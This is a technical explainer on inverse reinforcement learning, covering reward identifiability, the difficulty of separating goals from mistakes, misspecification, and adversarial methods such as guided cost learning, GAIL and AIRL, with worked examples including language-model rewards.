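Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit a given policy. They assumed the noisy expert of maximum causal entropy IRL, who chooses actions with probability π(a|s) = e^{Q(s,a) − V(s)}. Since Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, rearranging gives the reward. With λ as the weight on entropy (1 in the earlier formulas), it is

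$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\big]$$

The observer can calculate the first term from the policy, but can't determine v, the expert's value function. Any choice of v gives a reward that explains the policy perfectly, and the terms containing v are just shaping with Φ = −v. Counting the unknowns confirms this. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n free values, one for each state.

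The missing information is how much of an action's appeal lies in the action itself and how much in where it leads. Suppose a hiker at a fork takes a steep path to a summit about 85% of the time and otherwise takes a flat path to a car park, where the walk ends. The logarithm of the odds is then 1.7. Let x be how much more the hiker enjoys the steep path than the flat one, and y how much better the summit is than the car park. With λ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9,

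$$1.7 = x + 0.9\,y$$

One solution is x = −1 and y = 3, for a hiker who dislikes climbing but loves the view. Another is x = 1.7 and y = 0, for a hiker who enjoys climbing and doesn't care about the view.

Observing a second hiker with the same tastes but less patience can determine x and y. If this hiker's discount factor is 0.5 and they take the steep path 62% of the time, the logarithm of their odds is 0.5, so 0.5 = x + 0.5y. Subtracting one equation from the other gives y = 3, and therefore x = −1. Cao and colleagues proved more generally that if two experts share a reward but differ enough, in a precise sense, in their discount factors or in the transitions they face, the observer can recover the reward up to an additive constant.

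More precisely, a system of linear equations, with one equation for every state and action, must have only trivial solutions. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the reward stays ambiguous if shaping it with one potential in the first environment, and with another in the second, can produce the same altered reward. Even when the reward can be identified, small errors in the data can change the estimate greatly. If the two hikers' discount factors were 0.9 and 0.89, an error of 0.01 in the logarithm of one hiker's odds would change the estimate of y by 1. The observer must also know both discount factors and be right that the hikers have the same tastes.

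One environment can be enough to identify the reward if the expert has a deadline and the reward for each action stays the same over time. Kim and colleagues proved this in 2021 for actions with predictable outcomes, and Cao and colleagues extended it to random ones. The expert behaves differently in the same state as the deadline approaches, and the changes show how much future rewards affect its choices. There must also be some number of steps after which the expert could be in any state. Someone who has to alternate between home and work doesn't meet this condition. Adding c to every reward at home and subtracting c/γ from every reward at work, where γ is the discount factor, would leave their choices unchanged. A related condition applies to rewards that depend only on the state, as in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL).

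*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) extended the analysis to other kinds of data. The table gives the paper's results for an unlimited amount of each kind of data in one fixed environment. In the table, a "noisy" judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula.

| What the observer knows | What stays open about the reward |
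|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| How often a noisy expert takes each action | Shaping, and how the reward divides among an action's possible outcomes |
| The exact total reward of every complete path | Shaping with a potential of zero at the start, and rewards for steps that no path reaches |
| How often a noisy judge prefers one complete path to another | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and rewards for steps that no path reaches |
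| How often a noisy judge prefers one part of a path to another | Only rewards for impossible steps |

A noisy expert reveals more than a perfect one. A perfect expert never takes the second-best action, so the observer can't tell whether it is slightly worse or disastrous. A noisy expert sometimes takes it, and the observer can infer how much worse it is from how often that happens. This inference relies on the noise having exactly the form the observer assumes.

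### Rewards for answers and rewards for tokens

To apply the reward formula to text, take γ = 1 and measure the expert against a reference policy, with β in the role of λ. If we add up the formula over all the tokens of an answer y to a prompt x, the values of v at the intermediate texts cancel. Nothing can follow a finished answer, so v is zero there, and the total is the reward already derived for whole answers, with v(x) as its constant:

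$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + v(x)$$

The policy doesn't determine v(x), the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt. Knowing v(x) for one prompt doesn't help determine it for another, because a model can't turn one prompt into another by adding tokens. Annotators' comparisons don't determine v(x) either if they are only between answers to the same prompt, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses the difference between two rewards and v(x) cancels.

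The division of the total among the tokens is completely open. Suppose the prompt is "When does the pool open?" and there are three possible answers of three tokens each. Both divisions below give the same totals and the same policy:

| Answer | Total | All reward at the end | Reward spread over the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opens Monday | 1.6 | 0, 0, 1.6 | 1, 0.5, 0.1 |
| It opens soon | 0.7 | 0, 0, 0.7 | 1, 0.5, −0.8 |
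| It may vary | 0.4 | 0, 0, 0.4 | 1, −1, 0.4 |

The last column is a shaped version of the one before it. The potential is 0 for the prompt, 1 after "It", 1.5 after "It opens", 0 after "It may" and 0 for finished answers. Answers that begin with the same tokens share the rewards for those tokens, so any change to those rewards has to be offset in every one of these answers. If we gave "It" 1 and "opens" 0.5 but reduced the last token's reward only for "It opens Monday", the total for "It opens soon" would rise to 2.2, making it the best answer.

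The result for experts with a deadline doesn't help here, because it relies on seeing the same state at different times, and a text of three tokens only occurs after three steps. Comparing two writers with the same reward and different discount factors could in principle reveal the division, as it did for the two hikers, but nobody knows the discount factor of a person writing an answer. Exact scores for every complete answer would still leave the division undetermined, according to the results of Skalse and colleagues, but comparisons of partial answers could determine it.

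### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity does no harm if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. This is the case when training a model on the same prompts, because adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt doesn't change which policy is best. GRPO removes the constant anyway when it subtracts the group's mean reward. With γ = 1, how the reward is divided among tokens doesn't change the best policy either, although it can affect how quickly training finds it.

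Other uses of the same reward are less safe. If a team scores answers to thousands of different prompts and discards those below a threshold, it may throw away good answers to one prompt and keep bad answers to another, because the unknown constant differs between prompts. Token rewards also don't explain which words made an answer good, since "opens" gets 0 in one column of the table and 0.5 in the other. Changing the discount factor can also make the two columns' rewards train different policies. With γ = 1, "It opens Monday" scores 1.2 higher than "It may vary" in both columns. With γ = 0.9, the difference is 0.97 if all the reward comes at the end and 1.11 if it is spread out.

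New prompts pose a more serious problem, because demonstrations on one set of prompts do not constrain the rewards for another set unless the designer assumes that the same features matter in both. Those features, which come from the designer or from the network's training, determine the scores on new prompts.

The ambiguity also matters when the consequences of actions change. Suppose a landslide reroutes the hiker's paths, so that the steep one now leads to the car park and the flat one to the summit. The two rewards made identical predictions before the landslide, but now they differ. With x = −1 and y = 3, the logarithm of the odds falls to −3.7, and the hiker takes the steep path about 2% of the time. With x = 1.7 and y = 0, the hiker still takes it 85% of the time. In a conversation with several turns, the user's replies are part of the transitions, so rewards that fit conversations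 with one group of users equally well can make different predictions for a group that replies differently.

Skalse and colleagues proved that when rewards depend on the outcome of an action, the data are compatible with any average reward for an action whose transition probabilities change. Suppose driving a certain road leads to dry tarmac 90% of the time and ice 10% of the time, and the observer infers that the average reward for taking it is 0. The two outcomes might both be worth 0, or dry tarmac might be worth 1 and ice −9. If the road becomes icy half the time, the average is 0 in the first case and −4 in the second. The result doesn't apply to rewards that depend only on the state and the action.

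However, a reward doesn't have to be fully identified to transfer to a new environment. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that demonstrations from several environments can guarantee transfer if the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent.

### Separating goals from mistakes

All these results assume that the observer knows how the expert turns a reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward and a *planner*, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward from it.

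Without any assumption about the planner, which maps a person's reward to a policy, every reward is compatible with the person's behaviour. For any reward and any policy, some planner maps that reward to that policy, because a planner could ignore the reward and always return the same policy. An assistant trying to serve the person's reward therefore cannot rule out a large loss. Whatever policy it follows, there is a possible reward under which its loss is at least half the greatest loss that any policy could incur under any reward.

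Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They then give three absurd explanations that fit any policy:

- The planner ignores the reward and returns the observed policy, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.
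- The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

Adding very little code to a program for any correct explanation turns it into a program for the policy, because the code only has to apply the planner to the reward. No correct explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Each of the three absurd explanations adds only a few lines to that description, so all three are close to the shortest possible.

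A similar argument shows that we can't use simplicity to distinguish a reward from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of the reward in any sensible explanation and have the planner reverse it again before using it, the behaviour stays the same and the program is only slightly longer. For example, a person who tries to win at chess but plays badly behaves just like someone who tries to lose but is equally bad at losing.

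Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, in which case a preference for simplicity would count against it. Their main evidence is that a full account of human error must be very detailed. For example, thinking of an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and change their minds when someone words the question differently. This makes the conjecture plausible, but even if it were false, it would still be impossible to tell a reward from its opposite.

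The proofs depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character, but they would already have to know that explanation. More data wouldn't help, because the proofs hold even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every state.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand. Her opponent, Bob, can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and think Bob probably doesn't have those cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has them. Both rewards explain her call, even though they are exact opposites in this hand.

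### Assumptions about the planner

To choose between the possible rewards, an observer has to assume something about the planner that the data can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* because they include a judgement about what counts as a mistake. They conclude that people must share such assumptions, because people infer each other's goals all the time and often agree. They also suggest looking at how Alice reaches her decision. If her calculation uses the cards and ignores Bob's manner, she is probably playing for money, but this inference is sound only if the observer has correctly understood what the steps represent.

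Some researchers write biases into the planner, such as a tendency to look only a few steps ahead, and infer the bias and the reward together. Others try to learn the planner from data, starting from one that is nearly rational. Both approaches can go wrong if the list of biases is incomplete. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) considers drivers with limited attention, who may overlook patches of ice. To explain these drivers with standard IRL, the paper fits an extra reward for driving over ice. Such a reward may describe the behaviour reasonably well while treating an oversight as a preference. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on human error assumes a fixed policy, whereas people get better with practice.

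Sometimes the expert acts well but the record is incomplete. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clinician who acts on something missing from the patient's file. The treatment then looks like a poor choice, and standard IRL infers a misleading reward. The paper's method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the clinician's actions look optimal. Behaviour also depends on the expert's beliefs about how the world works. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the analysis of ambiguity to such beliefs and examines which actions an AI system might take in new conditions, given its past behaviour.

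The most common assumption is that people are roughly rational and make random errors. The usual version is Ramachandran and Amir's model, known as *Boltzmann rationality*, in which an action's probability is proportional to e^{αQ*(s,a)}. Here Q*(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and choosing optimally afterwards. If one of two actions has a value higher by 1, the expert chooses it 73% of the time when α = 1 and 95% of the time when α = 3. Mistakes that lose more value are rarer, and the best action is always the most common.

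Boltzmann rationality differs slightly from maximum causal entropy, which also counts the variety of later choices as a benefit. Suppose one door leads to a single room worth 1, and a second leads to a corridor with a choice of three rooms worth 0.5 each. With α = 1 and no discounting, a Boltzmann-rational person picks the first door 62% of the time. A maximum-causal-entropy person picks the second door 65% of the time, because the corridor's smoothed value is 0.5 + log 3 ≈ 1.6. The two models agree when there is only one choice to make, as when we treat a whole answer as a single action.

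### How wrong assumptions distort the reward

Real people follow none of these models exactly. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which departures from each model still let a learner infer a usable reward. Their learner has unlimited data and finds a reward that would produce the observed policy under its assumed model. They then test whether this reward has the same best policies as the true one or, more strictly, ranks all policies in the same order. The ranking matters because training often stops short of the best policy. In the table, the learner knows the correct transitions and discount factor.

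| Model the learner assumes | When it still finds the right best policies | When it still ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | Never, if the model is wrong | Never, even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann rationality | The expert takes every action sometimes, and the best ones most often | The expert is Boltzmann-rational with a different α |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | The expert follows the model with a different weight on entropy |

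Assuming Boltzmann rationality tolerates the widest range of actual behaviour, but only for identifying the best policy. Suppose a writer produces one of three answers, whose true rewards are 2 for a good one, 1 for a mediocre one and 0 for an awful one. The writer gives the good answer 60% of the time, the mediocre one 10% of the time and, by mistake, the awful one 30% of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with α = 1 takes the logarithms of these frequencies and shifts them so that the awful answer has a reward of 0. It infers rewards of 0.69 for the good answer and −1.10 for the mediocre one, so it correctly ranks the good answer first but wrongly ranks the awful answer above the mediocre one. If the writer had given the awful answer more than half the time, the learner would have ranked it first.

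A wrong discount factor or transition function removes the guarantee for all three models. For example, the impatient hiker has a discount factor of 0.5 and usually chooses the steep path. If the learner knows that the hiker dislikes climbing (x = −1) but assumes a discount factor of 0.9, it explains the hiker's choices by solving −1 + 0.9y = 0.5. It infers that y is about 1.67, when it is really 3. At the hiker's true discount factor, this inferred reward makes the steep path worse than the flat one by 0.17, so the learner would recommend the path that the hiker usually avoids. Skalse and Abate expected small errors in these quantities to do little damage, but their method could only classify two rewards as equivalent or not.

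In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replace this test with a distance. They remove the differences between rewards that don't matter, such as shaping, scale each reward to length 1, and take half the distance between the results. The distance is 0 when the two rewards rank all policies alike, and it can't exceed 1. Simply subtracting one reward from the other would be misleading. A reward and its double can be far apart even though they rank all policies alike, and a tiny reward and its negative are close together even though they rank policies in opposite orders. Using their distance, they conclude that very mild errors in the model of the expert can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

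Suppose an expert chooses one action 51% of the time and another 49%, and a slight bias reverses the figures. The rewards inferred with and without the bias then rank the actions in opposite orders, and after scaling, the distance between them is 1, the largest possible. Before scaling, the two actions differ in reward by only 0.04 with α = 1, so picking the wrong one loses very little reward. A policy that maximises the biased reward without any penalty will always take the wrong action, while one trained with a KL penalty and the original scale will barely change.

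A better neural network can't correct a wrong model of the expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) separates two sources of error. The network may be unable to represent the expert's policy, or the expert may not choose in the way the method assumes. In the second case, the method still returns a well-defined reward, but it may not be the expert's. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) similarly warns that a model with the wrong form can bias the estimated reward and invalidate predictions about what people would do if circumstances changed.

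*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more encouraging result for experts whose errors are consistent. It considers an expert who follows the assumed model perfectly but pursues a slightly wrong reward, which is the same in every environment. The inferred reward then transfers to new environments about as well as the expert's own behaviour does, apart from the usual error from limited data. The result also covers experts who are more or less random than the learner assumes, because this only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant. It excludes experts who always choose the same action in a given state, because the learner needs randomness in their choices to identify the reward. It also excludes experts who make different kinds of mistakes in different situations, such as a doctor who writes careful answers in the morning and hurried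 ones at the end of a shift.

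## Discriminators as reward signals

In the three-answer example, the reward was the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's probability for an answer to the reference policy's. A real expert supplies answers but not their probabilities, so a learner has to estimate this ratio from samples. It can do so by training a classifier to tell the expert's answers from the policy's.

### Generative adversarial networks

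The classifier comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN trains two models together. The *generator* produces outputs, such as pictures of faces. The *discriminator* receives a mixture of real and generated examples and estimates the probability D that each one is real. Training pushes the discriminator towards accurate estimates and the generator towards outputs that the discriminator classifies as real. In IRL, the generator is the policy and the real examples are the demonstrations.

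With equal numbers of expert and policy answers, the discriminator's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(D) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}\big[\log D(y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\big(1-D(y)\big)\big]$$

An answer y contributes −π_E(y) log D(y) − π(y) log(1 − D(y)) to this loss. If the discriminator can give every answer its own value, we can minimise each contribution separately. Setting the derivative with respect to D(y) to zero gives π_E(y)/D(y) = π(y)/(1 − D(y)), and therefore

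$$D^{*}(y) = \frac{\pi_E(y)}{\pi_E(y)+\pi(y)}, \qquad \log\frac{D^{*}(y)}{1-D^{*}(y)} = \log\frac{\pi_E(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

The second expression is the discriminator's *log-odds*. It equals the log ratio of the two distributions, although the discriminator has only ever seen samples from them. If the policy whose answers it sees is the reference policy, the log-odds are the maximum-entropy reward with β = 1:

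| Answer | Reference policy | Expert | D | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.25 | −1.10 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.61 |

Unequal numbers of expert and policy examples do little harm when the log-odds are used as the reward. With ten policy answers for every expert answer, all the log-odds fall by the same amount, log 10 ≈ 2.3, so the best policy stays the same.

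### Fixed and refitted discriminators

Whether a discriminator is a reward function depends on which policy supplies its negative examples. A discriminator trained against a fixed reference policy gives each answer a score that stays the same as the policy being trained changes. A team can store the discriminator and use it to train another model from the same reference.

GANs instead keep refitting the discriminator to the current generator. Once the policy matches the expert's distribution of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every answer, so all the log-odds are zero. The third answer is still the expert's most likely one, but it now scores the same as the others. A refitted discriminator measures only the remaining gap between the policy and the expert, so using the final one to train a new model would give every answer the same reward.

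The KL penalty also has opposite effects in the two cases. With fixed log-odds as the reward, the best policy is proportional to π_ref(π_E/π_ref)^{1/β}, which equals the expert's policy only when β = 1. With refitted log-odds, the average reward is −KL(π‖π_E), and with the penalty the best policy is proportional to (π_E π_ref^β)^{1/(1+β)}, a compromise between the expert and the reference. The table shows where training ends in the three-answer example.

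| Discriminator | β | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Fixed | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Fixed | No penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Refitted | 1 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Refitted | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Refitted | No penalty | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

With a fixed discriminator, a weak penalty lets the policy overshoot the expert, and without a penalty the policy gives the third answer every time. Refitting the discriminator corrects overshooting, because the discriminator then lowers the score of any answer the policy gives too often. In that case, the penalty only keeps the policy from matching the expert.

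These calculations assume a perfect discriminator. A real one is reliable only for the kinds of answers in its training data, and a fixed discriminator's data include no answers from the later policy. If the policy learns to give an odd kind of answer that neither the expert nor the reference policy gives, the fixed discriminator may score it highly and will never be corrected. Refitting the discriminator corrects such errors, but the reward then fades as training succeeds. Much of the research on adversarial IRL tries to refit the discriminator and still produce a reward that remains useful after training.

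### Guided cost learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, came to the same arrangement from maximum-entropy IRL. Their difficulty was the normalising sum Z. They estimated it by *importance sampling*, which draws paths τ from some distribution q and corrects for how often q produces each one:

$$Z \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{e^{r(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}$$

The accuracy of the estimate of Z depends heavily on q. In the three-answer example, with the reference policy included, Z is the sum of π_ref(y)e^{r(y)}, which is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1. Half of it comes from the third answer, which the reference policy gives only 10% of the time. Ten samples from the reference policy have a 35% chance of missing that answer, and when they do, the estimate averages about 0.56. If the samples come from the expert's distribution instead, each one contributes exactly 1, so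 the estimate is exact. The best q is therefore the policy that the correct reward would produce, which is also the policy that training aims to produce.

Guided cost learning approaches both together by repeating three steps:

1. Collect trajectories from the current policy and add them to a pool.
2. Adjust the reward, a neural network, to make the demonstrations more probable, using the pool to estimate Z.
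3. Improve the policy on the new reward plus an entropy bonus, limiting how far it can move in one round.

Earlier sample-based methods drew all their samples from one fixed distribution, and giving them more samples generally didn't help in simulations. Finn and colleagues demonstrated each task to a real two-armed robot 25 to 30 times by guiding its arm by hand. When the task was to place a plate gently in a dish rack, their method succeeded every time and the earlier method never did. With a reward they wrote themselves for this task, the robot was so rough that it cracked a plate.

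In the harder task, the robot had to pour almonds into a cup that it located by camera. It succeeded 84.7% of the time when it learned the reward and the policy together for each new cup position, but only 34% of the time when the researchers trained new policies on the finished reward. In the plate task, policies trained on the reused reward succeeded every time. Even an explicit reward may therefore be accurate only around the situations in which it was learned, and when this happens the paper suggests keeping the policy and discarding the reward.

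### GANs as maximum-entropy IRL

Guided cost learning has a reward and a sampler where a GAN has a discriminator and a generator. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved that the two methods are the same if the discriminator has a particular form. An ordinary discriminator has to learn the whole ratio between expert and policy. But half of that ratio may already be known. A language model, for example, reports the probability of any answer it could give. The discriminator can take this probability as an input and learn only the expert's half:

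$$D_\theta(y) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(y)}/Z}{e^{r_\theta(y)}/Z + \pi(y)}, \qquad \log\frac{D_\theta(y)}{1-D_\theta(y)} = r_\theta(y) - \log Z - \log \pi(y)$$

The proof has three parts. First, the value of Z that minimises the discriminator's loss is the importance-sampling estimate from guided cost learning. Second, with that Z, the gradient of the loss with respect to the reward's parameters θ is the maximum-entropy gradient. Third, a policy that maximises the expected log-odds also maximises expected reward plus entropy, because the average of −log π(y) is the entropy and log Z is a constant.

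*Energy-based models*, the third field in the title, use the same formula in another notation. They give each output an energy and make its probability proportional to e^{−energy}, so the energy is the reward with its sign reversed. Training them involves the same intractable sum.

This form of discriminator keeps the reward from fading. Adding log π_ref(y) to the log-odds gives the version with a reference policy, in which the network's reward for the third answer is 1.61. When the policy matches the expert, the term log(π_ref(y)/π(y)) is log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61, so the log-odds are zero. The training signal is then gone, but the network's reward is still 1.61, because changes in the policy affect only the other term. The best discriminator of this form has the same r_θ whatever the current policy is, which Finn and colleagues thought might make training more stable.

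The result assumes that the network can represent the right reward and that there are enough samples to fit it. It also requires a generator for which the probability of a given output can be computed, which is possible for language models but not for most GAN image generators.

### GAIL

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) questioned whether it is necessary to recover a reward when the goal is only a good policy. Their method, GAIL, uses an ordinary discriminator and discards it after training.

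Ho and Ermon begin with a policy's *occupancy measure*, the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. Two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same total under every reward. Ho and Ermon proved that inferring a reward by maximum causal entropy IRL and then training a policy on it amounts to choosing a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. How closeness is measured depends on how the IRL step penalizes complicated rewards. With no penalty, the match must be exact, which is useless with few demonstrations because the policy could never do anything absent from the data. If the rewards must be weighted sums of given features, the result is Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, which fails to imitate the expert when the features are badly chosen.

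Ho and Ermon designed a penalty between these extremes, under which the distance becomes the best score that a discriminator can achieve at separating the expert's state–action pairs from the policy's. Up to a constant, this is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}} = \mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi \,\|\, m) + \mathrm{KL}(\rho_E \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(\rho_\pi + \rho_E)$$

where ρ_π and ρ_E are the two occupancy measures, scaled to add up to 1. It is zero only when they are equal. The algorithm alternates between improving the discriminator on fresh samples and taking a small step of policy-gradient training on the reward −log(1 − D).

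The experiments used nine simulated control tasks whose rewards were known but hidden from the learners. For each task, Ho and Ermon trained an expert by ordinary reinforcement learning and recorded trajectories of about 50 steps. The table gives average scores for some of the tasks, and higher is better. In the first three, a simulated body has to run or walk. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target.

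| Task | Trajectories | Behaviour cloning | Feature matching | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 502 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −11.0 | – | −67.2 | −4.1 |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.8 | – | −8.3 | −4.1 |

With about 200 recorded steps, GAIL matched the expert on HalfCheetah, while behaviour cloning failed completely. On Reacher, cloning did better than GAIL with the smallest dataset, and GAIL's average score was below the −43.2 of a random policy. Adding an entropy bonus raised GAIL's average only to −32.4. For the running and walking tasks, the averages cover 50 trials of a trained policy but apparently not repeated training runs, so they give little idea of how often training fails.

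GAIL needed few demonstrations but a lot of computation. It took 75 million simulated steps to learn the humanoid task, while the smallest demonstration dataset had about 4,000 steps. Ho and Ermon say that training the expert with the true reward took a comparable number of simulated steps.

GAIL's theory covers only the policy because, as *Calibrating Energy-Based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) points out, the method bypasses the reward.

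### AIRL and changed dynamics

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted the reward as well, in a form that would still work if the environment changed. They first tested the discriminator from the equivalence proof, which judges complete trajectories. It worked only on the simplest of four control tasks, because a discriminator of whole trajectories easily overfits. Their own method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), judges single steps, with a learned function f and the policy's known probability for the action:

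$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

When the policy matches the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere, so f(s,a) must equal log π_E(a|s). This is a valid reward, but it transfers poorly to other environments because it only reflects how likely the expert was to take each action. In the hiker example, it would be −0.17 for the steep path and −1.87 for the flat one. Reaching the summit earns no reward of its own, so after the landslide the learner would still choose the steep path.

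Fu and colleagues therefore divided f into a reward g that depends on the state alone and a shaping term built from a second network, h:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The function g can't reward an action directly, so any preference between actions has to come from the states they lead to. The shaping term absorbs the long-term value of those states. Fu and colleagues proved that if the true reward depends only on the state and each action has one possible outcome, then at the optimum g is the true reward plus a constant and h is the expert's value function plus a constant.

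The proof also requires the transitions to link every state to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The condition fails for a person who has to alternate between home and work. It also fails for text, because two texts can follow from the same text in one step only if they differ in just their last token. AIRL's guarantee therefore doesn't settle how an answer's reward divides among its tokens.

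In small random problems with 16 states, the state-only version recovered the true reward. After the researchers changed the transitions, a policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal, while one trained on a reward that could depend on actions was barely better than random. In the first of two larger tasks, a point had to reach a goal in a maze whose wall moved between training and testing. Only the state-only version of AIRL reached the goal consistently. In the second, the researchers learned a reward from a four-legged "ant" running forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. The scores below are averages over five runs.

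| Method | Score with the disabled ant |
|---|---|
| GAIL's policy, reused unchanged | −58.8 |
| Whole-trajectory discriminator, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |

With AIRL's reward, the ant learned to turn round and crawl on its hind legs, which no demonstration showed, but it scored only about 40% of what the true reward achieved. The comparison with GAIL is uneven because GAIL's policy was not retrained on the new body, though GAIL has no usable reward for retraining it.

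Restricting the reward to states can also hurt performance. In the original HalfCheetah environment, the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the version whose reward could depend on actions and 1,811 for the expert. A state-only reward can't penalize effort, for example. *oIRL* (2020), which builds on AIRL, credits adversarial methods with "some success" in separating rewards from dynamics, which is a fair description of these results.

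### Choosing the transform

A discriminator's output, D, can be turned into a reward in several ways. GAIL uses −log(1 − D), AIRL uses the log-odds, and many image GANs use log D. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses D itself to train language models. All four rank answers in the same order, but training differs depending on which is used.

Each policy update holds the discriminator fixed and raises the probability of answers with high rewards. This reduces the divergence whose derivative with respect to π(y) is minus the reward, up to a constant. For example, if m is now the average of the expert's and the policy's distributions over answers, the derivative of KL(π_E‖m) is −π_E(y)/(π_E(y) + π(y)), which is −D(y), so using D as the reward reduces KL(π_E‖m). The same calculation gives the other rows of the table. The last column shows what happens in the three-answer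 example if the discriminator stays fixed at the reference policy and β = 1.

| Reward | Range | Divergence reduced, with refitting | Policy from a fixed discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 to 1 | KL(expert ‖ m) | 0.52, 0.33, 0.15 |
| log D | Below 0, no lower limit | KL(m ‖ expert) | 0.39, 0.39, 0.22 |
| −log(1 − D) | Above 0, no upper limit | Jensen–Shannon | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 |
| Log-odds | No limits | KL(policy ‖ expert) | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 |

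All four divergences are zero only when the policy matches the expert, so with perfect refitting and no other penalty, every choice of reward leads to the expert policy. With a fixed discriminator, only the log-odds reward does. The reward −log(1 − D) instead leads to the average of the reference policy and the expert.

Damani and colleagues label the transforms differently, by the value of the average reward once the discriminator has adjusted to each policy. For D, this value is a half minus a quarter of the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, the sum over answers of (π_E − π)²/(π_E + π). The two approaches give the same divergence, KL(π‖π_E), only for the log-odds. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, derive the log-odds reward for language models and contrast it with SFT, which minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π_E‖π).

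The range of the reward matters because discriminators make mistakes. If one wrongly gives an answer D = 0.9999, the reward is about 9.2 under the log-odds and can dominate a batch. If the reward is D itself, it can't exceed 1, but a bounded reward barely distinguishes between answers at either extreme. Two poor answers with D = 0.001 and D = 0.002 differ by 0.69 under the log-odds or log D, but by only about 0.001 under D or −log(1 − D). Early in training, when the discriminator can easily spot almost everything the policy produces, these small differences may be all the policy has to learn from. If GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, it enlarges these differences and any noise in them.

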